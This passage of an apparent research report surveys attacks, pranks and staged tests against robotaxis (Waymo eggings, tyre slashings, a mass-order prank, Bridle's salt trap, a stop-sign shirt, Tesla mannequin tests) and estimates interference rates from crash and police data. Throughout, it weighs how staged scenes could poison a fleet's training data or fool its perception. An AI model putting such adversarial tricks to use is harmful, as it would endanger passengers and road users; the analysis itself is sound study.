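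Denver's prosecutors declined to file charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," their spokesman, Matt Jablow, said. Waymo replied that it had suffered losses because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Jablow also said his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Officials were still investigating on 3 December 2026.

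Like the Santa Monica stackers, this man stages the same scene for one car after another. He seems to want the cars stuck and dirty, and he is probably not trying to influence training. Training on the eggs wouldn't change the software in any way useful to him, and they guarantee that Waymo will notice each scene and treat it as an attack.

### Attacks on occupied cars

Many of these attacks involved empty cars, but some involved cars with passengers. Mathews recalls that in about 2023 a man with a hatchet chased several Cruise robotaxis around San Francisco, some with passengers in them. Waymo said that passengers were in some of the cars whose tyres Burton allegedly slashed. On 21 September 2024 masked people filmed themselves spraying graffiti on three robotaxis in San Francisco's Mission District. Futurism reports that a passenger was in one of the cars at the time.

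In January 2026, a man shouted at Doug Fulop and his companions for paying a robot. Fulop said in The Star that the man did not seem to be on drugs or otherwise impaired. A police report supported Fulop's account of the attack. Waymo called the episode a "rare occurrence".

Two men trapped Sherman Watson in a Waymo at a stoplight in San Francisco's Marina District on 9 May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). One of them took hold of the bumper, and the car did not move. They then smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson said he feared they would kill him, and he later sought therapy. Nobody has reported what the men wanted.

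In other cases the attackers seem to have targeted the passenger rather than the car, taking advantage of the fact that a robotaxi stops when people block its way. Five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. He thought they were thieves. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo to harass the woman inside.

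The motive in one of the most violent cases may have had nothing to do with robotaxis. Prosecutors accuse a man of shooting and injuring a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old who were riding in a Waymo in Santa Monica on 22 June 2025. They also accuse him of trying to murder a police officer three days later, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *DA Hochman Announces Charges in the Attempted Murders* (2025). The victims' presence in a Waymo is not enough to classify the Santa Monica shooting as an attack on a robotaxi.

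### Stated, inferred and unknown motives

Few of these people have explained themselves. The table separates what they said from what others have said about them.

| Case | Motive stated by the person | Motive suggested by others | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haselton, Arizona, 2018 | Hatred of the cars; Uber's fatal crash | General unease about the testing | One year of probation |
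| O'Polka, Arizona, 2018 | Near miss with his son; unwillingness to be part of a test | Amusement, according to his wife | Police warning |
| Pinkham, Arizona, 2018 | Tired of the vans in his neighbourhood | None | Police warning |
| Chinatown fire, 2024 | None known | Resentment of technology; mischief | Charges against a 14-year-old |
| Burton, San Francisco, 2024 | None known | Personal distress, raised by her lawyer | Not-guilty plea; no known verdict |
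| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Slogans against immigration raids | Blocking traffic; destroying cameras | No known conviction |
| Quinn, San Francisco, 2025 | None known | A personal grudge against the cars | Four charges; no known verdict |
| Fulop's attacker, 2026 | Anger that riders were paying a robot | None | No known arrest |
| Watson's attackers, 2026 | None known | None | No known arrest |
| Denver man, 2026 | None known | Competition with ride-hailing drivers | No charges; still unidentified |

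The motives in the second column are the most reliable, but they still call for some caution. Haselton and Pinkham gave theirs to police officers, and Pinkham was drunk. O'Polka had time to choose his words for a reporter, and a frightened child is a more acceptable reason to give than the fun of braking hard.

The suggested motives often depend on who is suggesting them. After the Chinatown fire, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to US traffic safety regulators, saw people "reaching a boiling point" over technology they did not want, while Peskin saw hoodlums. Both were interpreting the same few minutes of video without having spoken to the attackers.

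If the distress that Burton's lawyer raised explains her actions, they may be poor evidence of public feeling towards robotaxis. The same may be true of Quinn, given his shouting and his long record of other offences, but there is no public diagnosis for either of them. There is also no sign that either was interested in what the cars would do weeks later.

### Whom the cameras catch

Robotaxis have cameras on every side, which helped police in the Haselton case and also in the Burton case, where the cars filmed most of the tyre slashings. From several recordings, investigators could see that they were looking for one person and one car, which would have been much harder to establish from 20 separate complaints about flat tyres.

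But police still have to identify the person whose face or vehicle appears in a recording. An officer in Chandler watched Waymo's video of the man in the PT Cruiser, and colleagues searched photographs of the registered owner's family, but they never found him. Denver police have photos, video and the Corolla, but they still haven't identified the man. The taggers in the Mission wore masks, which makes them harder to identify from video.

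Police also depend on Waymo's cooperation. In several Arizona cases, Waymo employees told officers that the company preferred not to prosecute, and one said police would need a warrant to get video. A spokesperson denied that Waymo was trying to avoid bad publicity and said the company had given police photos and videos. Waymo now tells reporters that it does not hand over footage without a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order.

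Waymo was more willing to pursue Burton. It reported the slashings to police and told KQED that it was "taking steps to recover the damages". Futurism has also covered Waymo suing vandals. A civil suit may be useful in a case like Denver's because it does not require a prosecutor to agree that a crime took place, but Waymo would first have to identify the people responsible.

Victims can have trouble getting evidence too. Waymo refused Watson's request for video of the attack on him, saying he had given no proper legal justification. Police classed the incident as malicious mischief. According to Barmann, they cannot seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges.

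The police record is therefore a skewed sample. Haselton threatened a van outside his own home, and O'Polka used his own Jeep. Burton allegedly kept going for three days in a rental car that its owner was already looking for. Local police already knew Quinn. People like this are far easier to catch than someone who attacks one car on foot, masked, and then goes home. Even in Chinatown, where many people were filming, police have announced only one suspect from a group of ten or more.

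The record also leaves out incidents that companies know about and don't report. Waymo knew of 30 or more attacks by the man in Denver, but one of its investigators had reported only seven of them to the police.

Someone who wanted to corrupt a fleet's training would be even less likely to appear in police or court records, because they wouldn't need to break a window, frighten a passenger or throw anything, and would want the scene to look ordinary. If Denver's prosecutors doubt that trapping cars and pelting them with eggs is a crime, a few cones in an open lane are unlikely to lead to an investigation, even if putting them there breaks a traffic rule. Most drivers would assume a road crew had left them.

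## Pranks, artworks and public tests that stage scenes for self-driving cars

Some people stage scenes for self-driving cars to see what the cars will do. They resemble a motivated manipulator more than most campaigners and vandals do, because they think about how the software reacts and arrange the scene accordingly. They also tend to publish the results, so their methods are fairly easy to reconstruct.

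### Two dead-end streets in San Francisco

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, gathered about 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. They all ordered a Waymo at the same time, and nobody got in. According to Walz, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), the cars left after about ten minutes, Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, and the company eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

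Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025), also written with help from AI, puts the street near Coit Tower, while SFist (2025) guessed that it was near the Presidio, in another part of the city. Fifty people ordered a Waymo, but fewer than the 50 cars mentioned in headlines may have arrived. According to the car news site Carscoops, Waymo said its service can detect a burst of requests and limit the rides to one area, which kept more cars from coming.

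Walz called the prank a "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a server with requests until it can't serve anyone else. His group used the app as customers do, without breaking into anything, and the cars at the end of the street mostly encountered each other. The prank mainly affected the system that sends out cars, not how the cars perceive the road.

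He seems to have done it for fun. He wrote that everyone was giddy and that he felt "back in middle school". In The Star's *The tech jester who pranks San Francisco* (2025), a New York Times profile from shortly before he revealed the prank, he says his side projects amuse him and keep him sharp. They include a fake steakhouse he opened for one night and a website that tracked parking officers. He said nothing about wanting to change how Waymos drive, and he praised the company's response, comparing the surge in demand to the end of a big concert.

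Hoodline quotes someone who feared that people would use the trick to jam city centres on election day. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents it as an example of robotaxis' exposure to cyberattacks. But Waymo had charged every participant a fee, so it presumably had an account and payment details for each of them, which would make the trick a poor way to begin a secret campaign.

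Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes how another San Francisco resident tried to keep Waymos out of a dead-end street. In October 2025, after complaints to the city had apparently failed, the resident put out an orange cone with a sign asking human drivers to put the cones back after driving in, so that the cones would keep blocking Waymos.

This resident had a reason to want a lasting change in where the cars went, and a fake closure might achieve that without any retraining. Anyone who read the sign, including any Waymo employee looking at the recording, would learn its purpose, so the resident was evidently not trying to deceive the company.

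### Bridle's salt circle

On 14 March 2017 the artist James Bridle surrounded a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece with a double circle of salt. The outer line was dashed and the inner one solid, so a car that obeyed road markings could drive in but not out. In *Autonomous Trap 001*, Bridle (2017) describes the work as ground markings to trap autonomous vehicles and lists that one performance.

Bridle says in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding* that the car in the salt circle video "is not autonomous". It was an ordinary car that Bridle had fitted with cameras and sensors and driven around for days to collect data for a neural network, which learned to stay in its lane and react to other vehicles, within narrow limits. Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001* is less careful, saying that Bridle built a self-driving car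 and that the car in the circle is trapped. The video illustrates an idea but is not evidence that such markings would hold a commercial robotaxi.

Bridle gained an artwork, shown in Berlin that year, and a way to make a political point. In Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle calls the trap a form of resistance and sees no reason why cab drivers shouldn't chalk white lines on side streets to derail the self-driving Ubers that put them out of work. Some people suspect that competition for work also motivated the egging in Denver, although nobody has confirmed it.

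Bridle had collected training data and knew that a car's reaction to the circle would depend on what its software had learned. But the artist described the trap as an adversarial example, a situation designed to fool a machine-learning system by exploiting what it has already learned. Data poisoning, by contrast, changes what a system learns. Bridle even suggested that developers could use such tricks to teach their systems to resist them.

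### A stop sign on a shirt

Jason Carr, an Arizona man who makes videos about e-bikes, tested Waymos on public streets. He came out from behind some parked cars in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, and a Waymo stopped. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry on the test from May 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*.

Viewers objected that the car might have stopped because a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, so Carr tried again from the sidewalk. Mulach, a journalist at the Australian site CarExpert, reports that Waymos stopped in three of four further tests, and that a stopped car set off again when Carr hid the shirt or walked away. Carscoops reports that the cars were less consistent when Carr tried it in the dark, possibly because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

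This was a sensible experiment, because moving to the sidewalk made the viewers' explanation less likely and hiding the shirt helped separate its effect from that of the man wearing it. But four tests are too few to show how often the trick works, and it would have helped if he had stood in the same place in a plain shirt while several Waymos went by.

Carr thought the cars might be mistaking him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, Waymo would have to be careful how it trained the software in response, because a car that learned to ignore stop signs on people might also ignore a real road worker. Correct labelling matters here, as it does when someone puts a cone on a car's hood, and Carr's videos made the labelling easier for Waymo.

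People need no props to test whether a self-driving car will yield. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) warned against playing chicken with a Tesla Cybercab by jumping in front of it. Researchers have studied similar temptations much more safely, using recruited volunteers.

### Mannequins and a painted wall

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers and brakes, but in customers' cars a driver must be ready to take over. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, wants US regulators to ban the software from public roads. Dan O'Dowd, who founded and funds the group, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers.

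IoT World Today (2022) reported that a professional driver tested a Tesla for the group on a California racetrack on 21 June 2022, and that the car consistently hit a stationary, child-sized mannequin. O'Dowd also ran for the US Senate that year, and banning the software was his only issue.

*Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that the video drew about a million views and that Tesla demanded its removal. Tesla's lawyers relied on a claim by Electrek, a Tesla-friendly website, that the software had never been on. The group answered with a sworn statement that it had been on. Some Tesla fans tried to repeat the test with real children to prove the video wrong, until YouTube's moderators intervened.

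The group staged a more elaborate scene in Austin on 12 June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service there. Its coordinator, Arthur Maltin, borrowed a Model Y through Tesla's 48-hour test drive and rented a school bus, according to The Austin Chronicle. He sat in the driver's seat without touching the wheel or the brakes. The bus had its stop sign out and its red lights flashing, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. The car passed the bus and hit the mannequin.

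Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) reports that the volunteers repeated the test seven times in case the first result was a fluke, and that the car hit the mannequin in all eight runs. The Dawn Project's press release (2025) also reports eight runs, but NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports six.

Sceptics had some reasonable objections. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, points out that the car did brake, but too late, and quotes commenters who thought a human would have hit the mannequin too. Others suggested the software might distinguish a dummy from a child. Neither objection explains why the car failed to stop for the school bus. The test car was not a robotaxi, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the robotaxis would run the same software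 as any new Model Y.

O'Dowd's critics have accused him of working on behalf of rival carmakers. In Wilkins's *Disturbing Test Shows What Happens When Tesla Robotaxi Sees a Child Mannequin*, he says he has never been willing to short Tesla (bet on its share price falling), and he praises Waymo. Whatever his reasons, his campaign depends on Tesla's software failing in public on its own. If he corrupted its training, Tesla could blame him for the failures.

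The same goes for companies that sell competing technology. The Drive describes a 2022 demonstration by Luminar, a lidar maker, in which a Tesla hit a child-sized mannequin, while a car with Luminar's sensor detected it. If a rival can find a scene that Tesla's software already handles badly, it can legally film that scene and has little reason to try to make the software worse.

According to InsideEVs, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with a popular YouTube channel, tested in March 2025 whether a wall painted to look like the road ahead could fool a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system. He took the idea from the Road Runner cartoons. 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025) reports that the Tesla hit the wall at 40 mph, while a Lexus with Luminar's lidar stopped in time.

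OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes the event as a hazard rather than an incident because the wall was Styrofoam and nobody was hurt. Rober got a striking video and Luminar got a flattering comparison, regardless of what Tesla's software might learn later.

Tests on customers' Teslas may still end up in the company's training data. Hetzner describes the drivers using Full Self-Driving as a constant source of data for improving it, with more than 40 million miles driven by August 2022. But O'Dowd's experience suggests that staging a scene is an unreliable way to change how a fleet drives. His group first warned Tesla about school buses in November 2022 and later bought a Super Bowl advertisement about them, yet he says the company still hadn't fixed the problem by June 2025. Tesla may have had other priorities, and it is unclear whether it trained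 on any of the test recordings.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of them, filmed it going through an exploding firework in the middle of an intersection (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*). Another, which was empty, caught fire after driving over a firework near Connecticut Street.

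The two fireworks were probably ordinary holiday ones that happened to be in the way. People were setting off illegal fireworks all over the city that night, and an intersection is an obvious open space to use. Someone could have put either firework there to see what a Waymo would do. People in a San Francisco crowd had aimed fireworks at Nathan Flurry's Waymo in February 2024. But neither Maxwell nor Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, mentions anyone waiting for a robotaxi or claiming responsibility.

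Waymo is in a better position to check, because its recordings might show whether someone lit the firework as the car approached, or let other cars pass first. But the answer may matter little for training, since the car should avoid a lit firework whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

A passer-by who remembered Walz's prank could also easily have mistaken a traffic jam that night for another one. Several Waymos waited in a line behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and the queue of cars behind them stretched into the Presidio. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. A fleet encounters plenty of strange scenes that nobody staged, which would make a few deliberate ones harder to notice.

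### Would a manipulator post the video?

| Case | Vehicle | Repetition | What the person or group gained | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-car prank, 2025 | Waymos in service | One evening | Amusement, an audience | Walz's posts three months later |
| Cone with a sign, 2025 | Waymos in service | Cones meant to stay in place | Possibly a quieter street | The sign itself |
| Salt circle, 2017 | Bridle's ordinary research car | One listed performance | Art, a political point | Photographs, video, an exhibition |
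| Stop-sign shirt, 2024 | Waymos on public streets | At least five tries | An audience | Carr's videos |
| Dawn Project, 2022 and 2025 | Teslas with a driver, one of them borrowed | Dozens of tests overall | Publicity for a ban | Videos, advertisements, a live event |
| Painted wall, 2025 | Tesla with driver assistance | One reported crash | An audience | Rober's video |

Several of these people and groups have abilities that manipulation aimed at training would require. Carr changed his set-up to rule out another explanation, which is more methodical than the Santa Monica residents' trial and error. Walz got some 50 people to act at the same moment. The Dawn Project has the money and patience to test one company's software over several years. Carr's shirt also shows that a convincing scene can be cheap to stage.

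Publishing the results makes sense for a tester, who has what they want as soon as the car reacts on camera. It doesn't make sense for someone who wants to corrupt training, because they need the company not to notice anything before a later software release, and a video could help engineers find the car's recordings of the scene and remove them or label them properly.

However, publication can come too late. Waymo reacted to Walz's prank the same evening, but he waited three months before posting about it. A less conspicuous scene might go unnoticed for that long, and by then the company might already have trained on the recordings.

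A popular video can also inspire imitators, as the Tesla fans showed. If enough people copied a trick like Carr's, a fleet might record the same odd scene many times without anyone intending to affect its training. There are no reports of this happening on a large scale.

Most of these cases are public only because the people involved publicised them. If someone wore a stop-sign shirt in front of ten Waymos and told nobody, Waymo would have much the same recordings as it has of Carr, but the press would have nothing to report.

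## How often interference happens: crash reports, police records and mileage

The known cases show that people interfere with robotaxis for many reasons, but not how often they do it. Calculating a rate requires a count of incidents and the distance the cars drove over the same period. Waymo publishes its distance, but nobody publishes a full count of incidents. The closest official records are designed to identify faults in the cars rather than hostile acts by people.

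### What companies must report

Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash only if the automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

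Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle is towed, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact that left a mark. Now they generally have to report a crash that only damages property only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must still report smaller damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it did the striking.

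If a driver deliberately nudged a waiting Waymo and left a $300 dent, the incident would have entered the federal data in May 2025 but not in July, because NHTSA had changed its reporting rules in between. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. That makes sense for finding defects, but robotaxis are usually stationary when people interfere with them, so the change probably removed some deliberate bumps too. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that interference had declined.

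It is less clear whether companies must report attacks by people on foot. Someone who kicks in a door has damaged a car with no other vehicle involved, which might make even a cheap repair reportable. But NHTSA wrote the order with traffic in mind, and a company might decide that such an attack is not a crash. Companies have reported attacks as crashes under California's separate rule. Two of the first six reports they filed there in 2018 described people attacking the cars, according to Government Technology's *Robot Cars Get Brunt of Human Rage in California Incidents*.

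Blocking a car without touching it does not count as a crash. Putting a cone on its hood usually doesn't either, because the cone does no damage. Hoodline (2026) describes a man who covered a robotaxi's sensors in 2024 while passengers were inside, which also would not count unless he broke something. The eggs in Denver hit the cars, but prosecutors there saw no damage.

Most blocked cars don't contribute to crashes, but one can still enter the data if it contributes to a crash between other vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 after a routing error. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The crash would also have been reportable if a person had caused the stop.

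This gap is likely to remain. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra work involved. It also declined to collect mileage data. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give people another chance to ask for both.

### Crash studies that did not code intent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, analyzed the federal reports in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 unique incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were events they did not consider crashes. They also excluded two with unusable narratives, which left 736.

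For each incident, they coded the type of crash, whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did not code whether anyone had acted on purpose, so their results don't include a count of attacks.

Thirty-nine of the 736 incidents involved contact with a pedestrian, and the authors judged 33 of these too minor for a police report. Those 33 could include people slapping the hood, but also people walking into a stopped car while looking at a phone. Some attacks may also be among the 76 incidents that the authors did not consider crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car.

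Dividing the 39 contacts by the roughly 50 million driverless miles in the same study would not give a valid rate, because the contacts involve every company and include cars with a human driver on board, while the miles are only Waymo's. Only one pedestrian crash during those miles was possibly serious enough for a police report. That is 0.02 per million miles, and nothing suggests that the pedestrian caused the crash on purpose.

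NHTSA's own analysis of the crashes also leaves out motive. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 by how the vehicles moved, using categories such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes. A driver who reversed into a Waymo out of spite would presumably fall into the same category as one who misjudged a parking space.

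In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to extract information from 970 California crash reports going back to 2014. They had no category for deliberate acts either, and 212 reports were classed as "other or ambiguous". Those 212 could include attacks as well as reports too vague to classify. The California files also have gaps. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found no state report from Waymo on a six-car pile-up in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog. The state reports concern test vehicles, which may explain the omission, but records that lack a fatal crash are a poor source for counting minor damage such as broken mirrors.

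The tick boxes on the federal form are not much help in measuring interference, because they don't reliably record whether a car touched a pedestrian, let alone why. Callon (2024) counted 617 crashes up to May 2024 in *NHTSA Autonomous Vehicle Crash Data*, a summary for Montana legislators. Companies had marked only four of them as collisions with a pedestrian and 58 as "Other, see Narrative". Teoh and his co-authors found 39 pedestrian contacts by reading the narratives. Their data ran seven months longer, but that probably doesn't account for a tenfold difference.

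Anyone who wants to count attacks has to read the crash narratives, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of those confidential. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts its narratives entirely. The work is also growing. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, and Teoh and colleagues call coding them by hand unsustainable. Researchers could presumably use a language model like the one Alam used to look for signs of intent, but nobody seems to have published a study that does this for all the federal reports.

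A journalist's review in Understanding AI covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. Only one looked intentional. An SUV cut off a Waymo, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so deliberate ramming with serious results seems to be very uncommon, at less than 0.01 per million miles. The review covers only a small part of interference, most of which is much milder.

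Researchers can record hostile behaviour if they set out to. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) reports ten cases of people harassing or obstructing a car that looked driverless, across five studies in three countries. But the abstract does not include the number of people or miles those studies covered, so the ten cases cannot be used to calculate a rate.

### Police counts and the word "rare"

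Police records provide better evidence of motive, but they are patchy. The best early count is still the 21 attacks on Waymo's test vans in Chandler, Arizona. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* dates them all to one year, while KTAR News reported that they took place over about two years.

Gardner Business Media's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that the vans were driving more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona, or about nine million a year. That is about 2.3 attacks per million miles if the 21 attacks happened over one year, and 1.2 if they happened over two. The true rate was probably higher, because the mileage covers the whole state but the attacks cover only one city. Waymo also told journalists that it reported incidents it considered dangerous, which suggests that it did not report others.

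If the Arizona rate still held at today's four million miles a week, people would attack Waymos about 240 to 480 times a year. This is only an illustration, because the Arizona vans were a novelty, nearly all had an employee at the wheel, and the same person may have carried out some of the 21 attacks.

More recent police figures come from individual investigations, such as those into the 17 tyre slashings in San Francisco or the eggings in Denver. No police force appears to publish a running total of attacks on robotaxis. Officials do track parking tickets closely enough that Electrek (2026) could report that Waymos had received 577 at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf.

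Waymo called the attack on Doug Fulop's car a "rare occurrence". That is probably true for any one passenger, but "rare" could describe either a handful of incidents or thousands. The company had given 10 million paid rides by late May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and by February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week. At that rate, if people attacked or blocked 100 Waymos every week, there would be about one incident for every 4,000 rides, and over 5,000 incidents a year.

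Waymo's response to the Arizona attacks was even less informative. The company said they involved "a small fraction" of the 25,000 miles its vans drove each day. That would be true even if there were a hundred attacks a day, because each attack happens in one spot.

On its safety data page, Waymo gives its driverless mileage by city and compares its injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers. It does not appear to have published how many of its cars people attack, block or stop with traffic cones, how often it calls the police, or how many cars it takes off the road for repairs.

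Waymo can count how often its cars stall. After the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, it told California's utilities regulator that 1,593 vehicles had stalled for at least two minutes, according to Hoodline. The figure probably counts stalls, with some cars stalling more than once, because Electrek puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 1,200 cars nine months later. A regular count like this would set an upper limit on how often people hold a Waymo still for two minutes or more. That limit could be far too high unless Waymo also recorded the causes, because a power cut alone can produce more than a thousand stalls.

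### One man in Denver as a rate

The man in Denver shows how much one person can add to a rate. If his 30 known incidents since Waymo's September launch there took twelve weeks, and the fleet drove four million miles a week, his contribution is easy to work out:

30 incidents ÷ 12 weeks = 2.5 incidents a week

2.5 incidents ÷ 4 million miles = about 0.6 incidents per million miles

In terms of rides, that is about one incident for every 160,000.

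Stumpf's figure of four million miles a week is fairly well supported. Waymo's driverless total rose from 170 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, an average of 3.9 million a week. The weekly mileage may have been higher by the autumn. Stumpf, writing in December, gives a total of more than 270 million miles, which Waymo had already reached in June, so his weekly figure may be just as old. At five million miles a week, the man's contribution would fall to 0.5 per million miles.

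The period was at most about twelve weeks, because The Denver Post reported the 30 incidents on 24 November. If the service started at the end of September, the period was eight weeks and the result rises to about 0.9.

Tangermann says the man egged Waymos seven times in October. At that pace, 30 incidents would have taken more than four months, so either he egged them much more often in September and November or the October count is incomplete. That count may include only the incidents that Waymo reported to the police.

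Whatever the exact inputs, the figure of 0.6 divides one man's acts in one city by the miles of a fleet spread across the country, and it leaves out everyone else who interfered with a Waymo that autumn. It is therefore not the rate at which people interfere with Waymos. The rate in Denver must be far higher, because this man posed no risk to Waymos in other cities, such as Phoenix. Waymo's page does not list Denver's mileage, but if the city accounted for 1% of the fleet's miles, the local rate would be more than 60 per million.

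### Thirty incidents or one person

The usual margin of error for a count like this comes from the Poisson formula, which assumes that each event happens independently of the others. For 30 incidents in 48 million miles, it gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 0.9 per million miles. This range is more precise than the data justify, because the incidents were not all independent. One man threw all the eggs, so the later egg incidents are weak evidence of how many other people would do the same.

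Counting people instead gives one offender in 48 million miles, or 0.02 per million miles. The same formula then gives a range from almost zero to 0.12, which better reflects how little we can learn from a single case. Even this range overstates what we can learn, since the case came to attention because something unusual had happened.

The choice between incidents and people can reverse the picture of who is responsible:

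| Case | Incidents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Denver eggings, 2026 | At least 30 | 1 |
| Burton, 2024 | 17 charged | 1 |
| Quinn, 2025 | 4 charged | 1 |
| Chinatown fire, 2024 | 1 | About 10 or more |

Three people account for 51 of these 52 incidents, if the allegations are true. But most of the people in the table were in the Chinatown crowd, which appears as a single incident.

Repeat offenders also make short-term rates nearly useless for prediction. If the slashings Burton allegedly committed over three days had continued at the same pace for a year, more than 2,000 Waymos would have been slashed, but police arrested Burton. One arrest in Denver could likewise reduce the known rate of egging there to zero without changing anyone else's opinion of robotaxis.

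The number of incidents matters more to a company that has to clean the cars, or to an engineer who wants to know how many odd recordings are coming in. To estimate how many people are willing to act against a fleet, it is better to count people. For example, the four charges that the San Francisco District Attorney's Office brought against Quinn are evidence of only one such person.

### Errors in both directions

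| Source of error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Dramatic attacks spread on video, and many outlets cover the same one | Attacks seem more common than they are |
| Nobody has to report a car that people block without damage | Obstruction seems less common than it is |
| Waymo decides which incidents to take to the police | Police counts are too low |
| Federal reporting rules became looser in June 2025 | Later counts are too low compared with earlier ones |
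| The fleet is growing quickly | Incidents rise even if people are no more hostile |
| Waymo enters new cities, where the cars are a novelty | Early local rates may be too high to apply elsewhere |

Fleet growth is probably the easiest of these to underestimate. Waymo drove about 101 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the three and a half years of the IIHS study. At a constant rate of attacks per mile, those six months would have had twice as many attacks as the entire study period. One would therefore expect news reports of "more and more" attacks even if the public's attitude had not changed.

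Growth can also make a rate too high, if someone divides this autumn's incidents by last year's mileage. And the growth is uneven. Electrek reports that Waymo recently won approval to expand across 18 California counties, many of them presumably quieter than central San Francisco. Adding suburban miles could lower the average rate even if the rate downtown stayed the same.

The missing obstruction reports are probably the largest error. Standing in front of a car is easier than smashing it and much less likely to lead to arrest, so it may well be more common. Safe Street Rebel stopped about ten cars on its best night, and no one has counted the blockages in Santa Monica. A few groups like these could cause more blockages than there are attacks in the police files, and none would appear in the federal data.

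Outsiders cannot calculate how far the errors cancel out, because nobody knows how many blockages go unreported for each one that makes the news. Other robotaxi companies are even harder to assess. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so even a perfect list of attacks on Zoox or Tesla robotaxis would not be enough to calculate a rate.

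If the police count is right, the Denver incidents alone mean that Waymo's fleet had at least about half an incident per million miles in autumn 2026. Counting people instead of incidents, the minimum is one known offender in roughly 50 million miles. The public record gives no maximum for either figure and no reliable fleet-wide rate.

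## Field studies, surveys and experiments on exploiting cautious vehicles

Crash reports and police files leave out everyone who met a robotaxi and did nothing unusual. Researchers who film a vehicle's encounters, or ask volunteers to walk in front of one, can count those people too. The behaviour they study is mostly people going first when they should have waited, which is much milder than arson or tyre slashing.

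### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

The best-known prediction comes from Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which compares crossing the road to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and neither wants a collision. Pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

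Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). They also describe a similar game called Leader, which they think fits real traffic better. In Leader, it is worse for both sides to wait than to let the other go, because two people who both wait still have to sort out who goes first. This is how a pedestrian would rank the outcomes:

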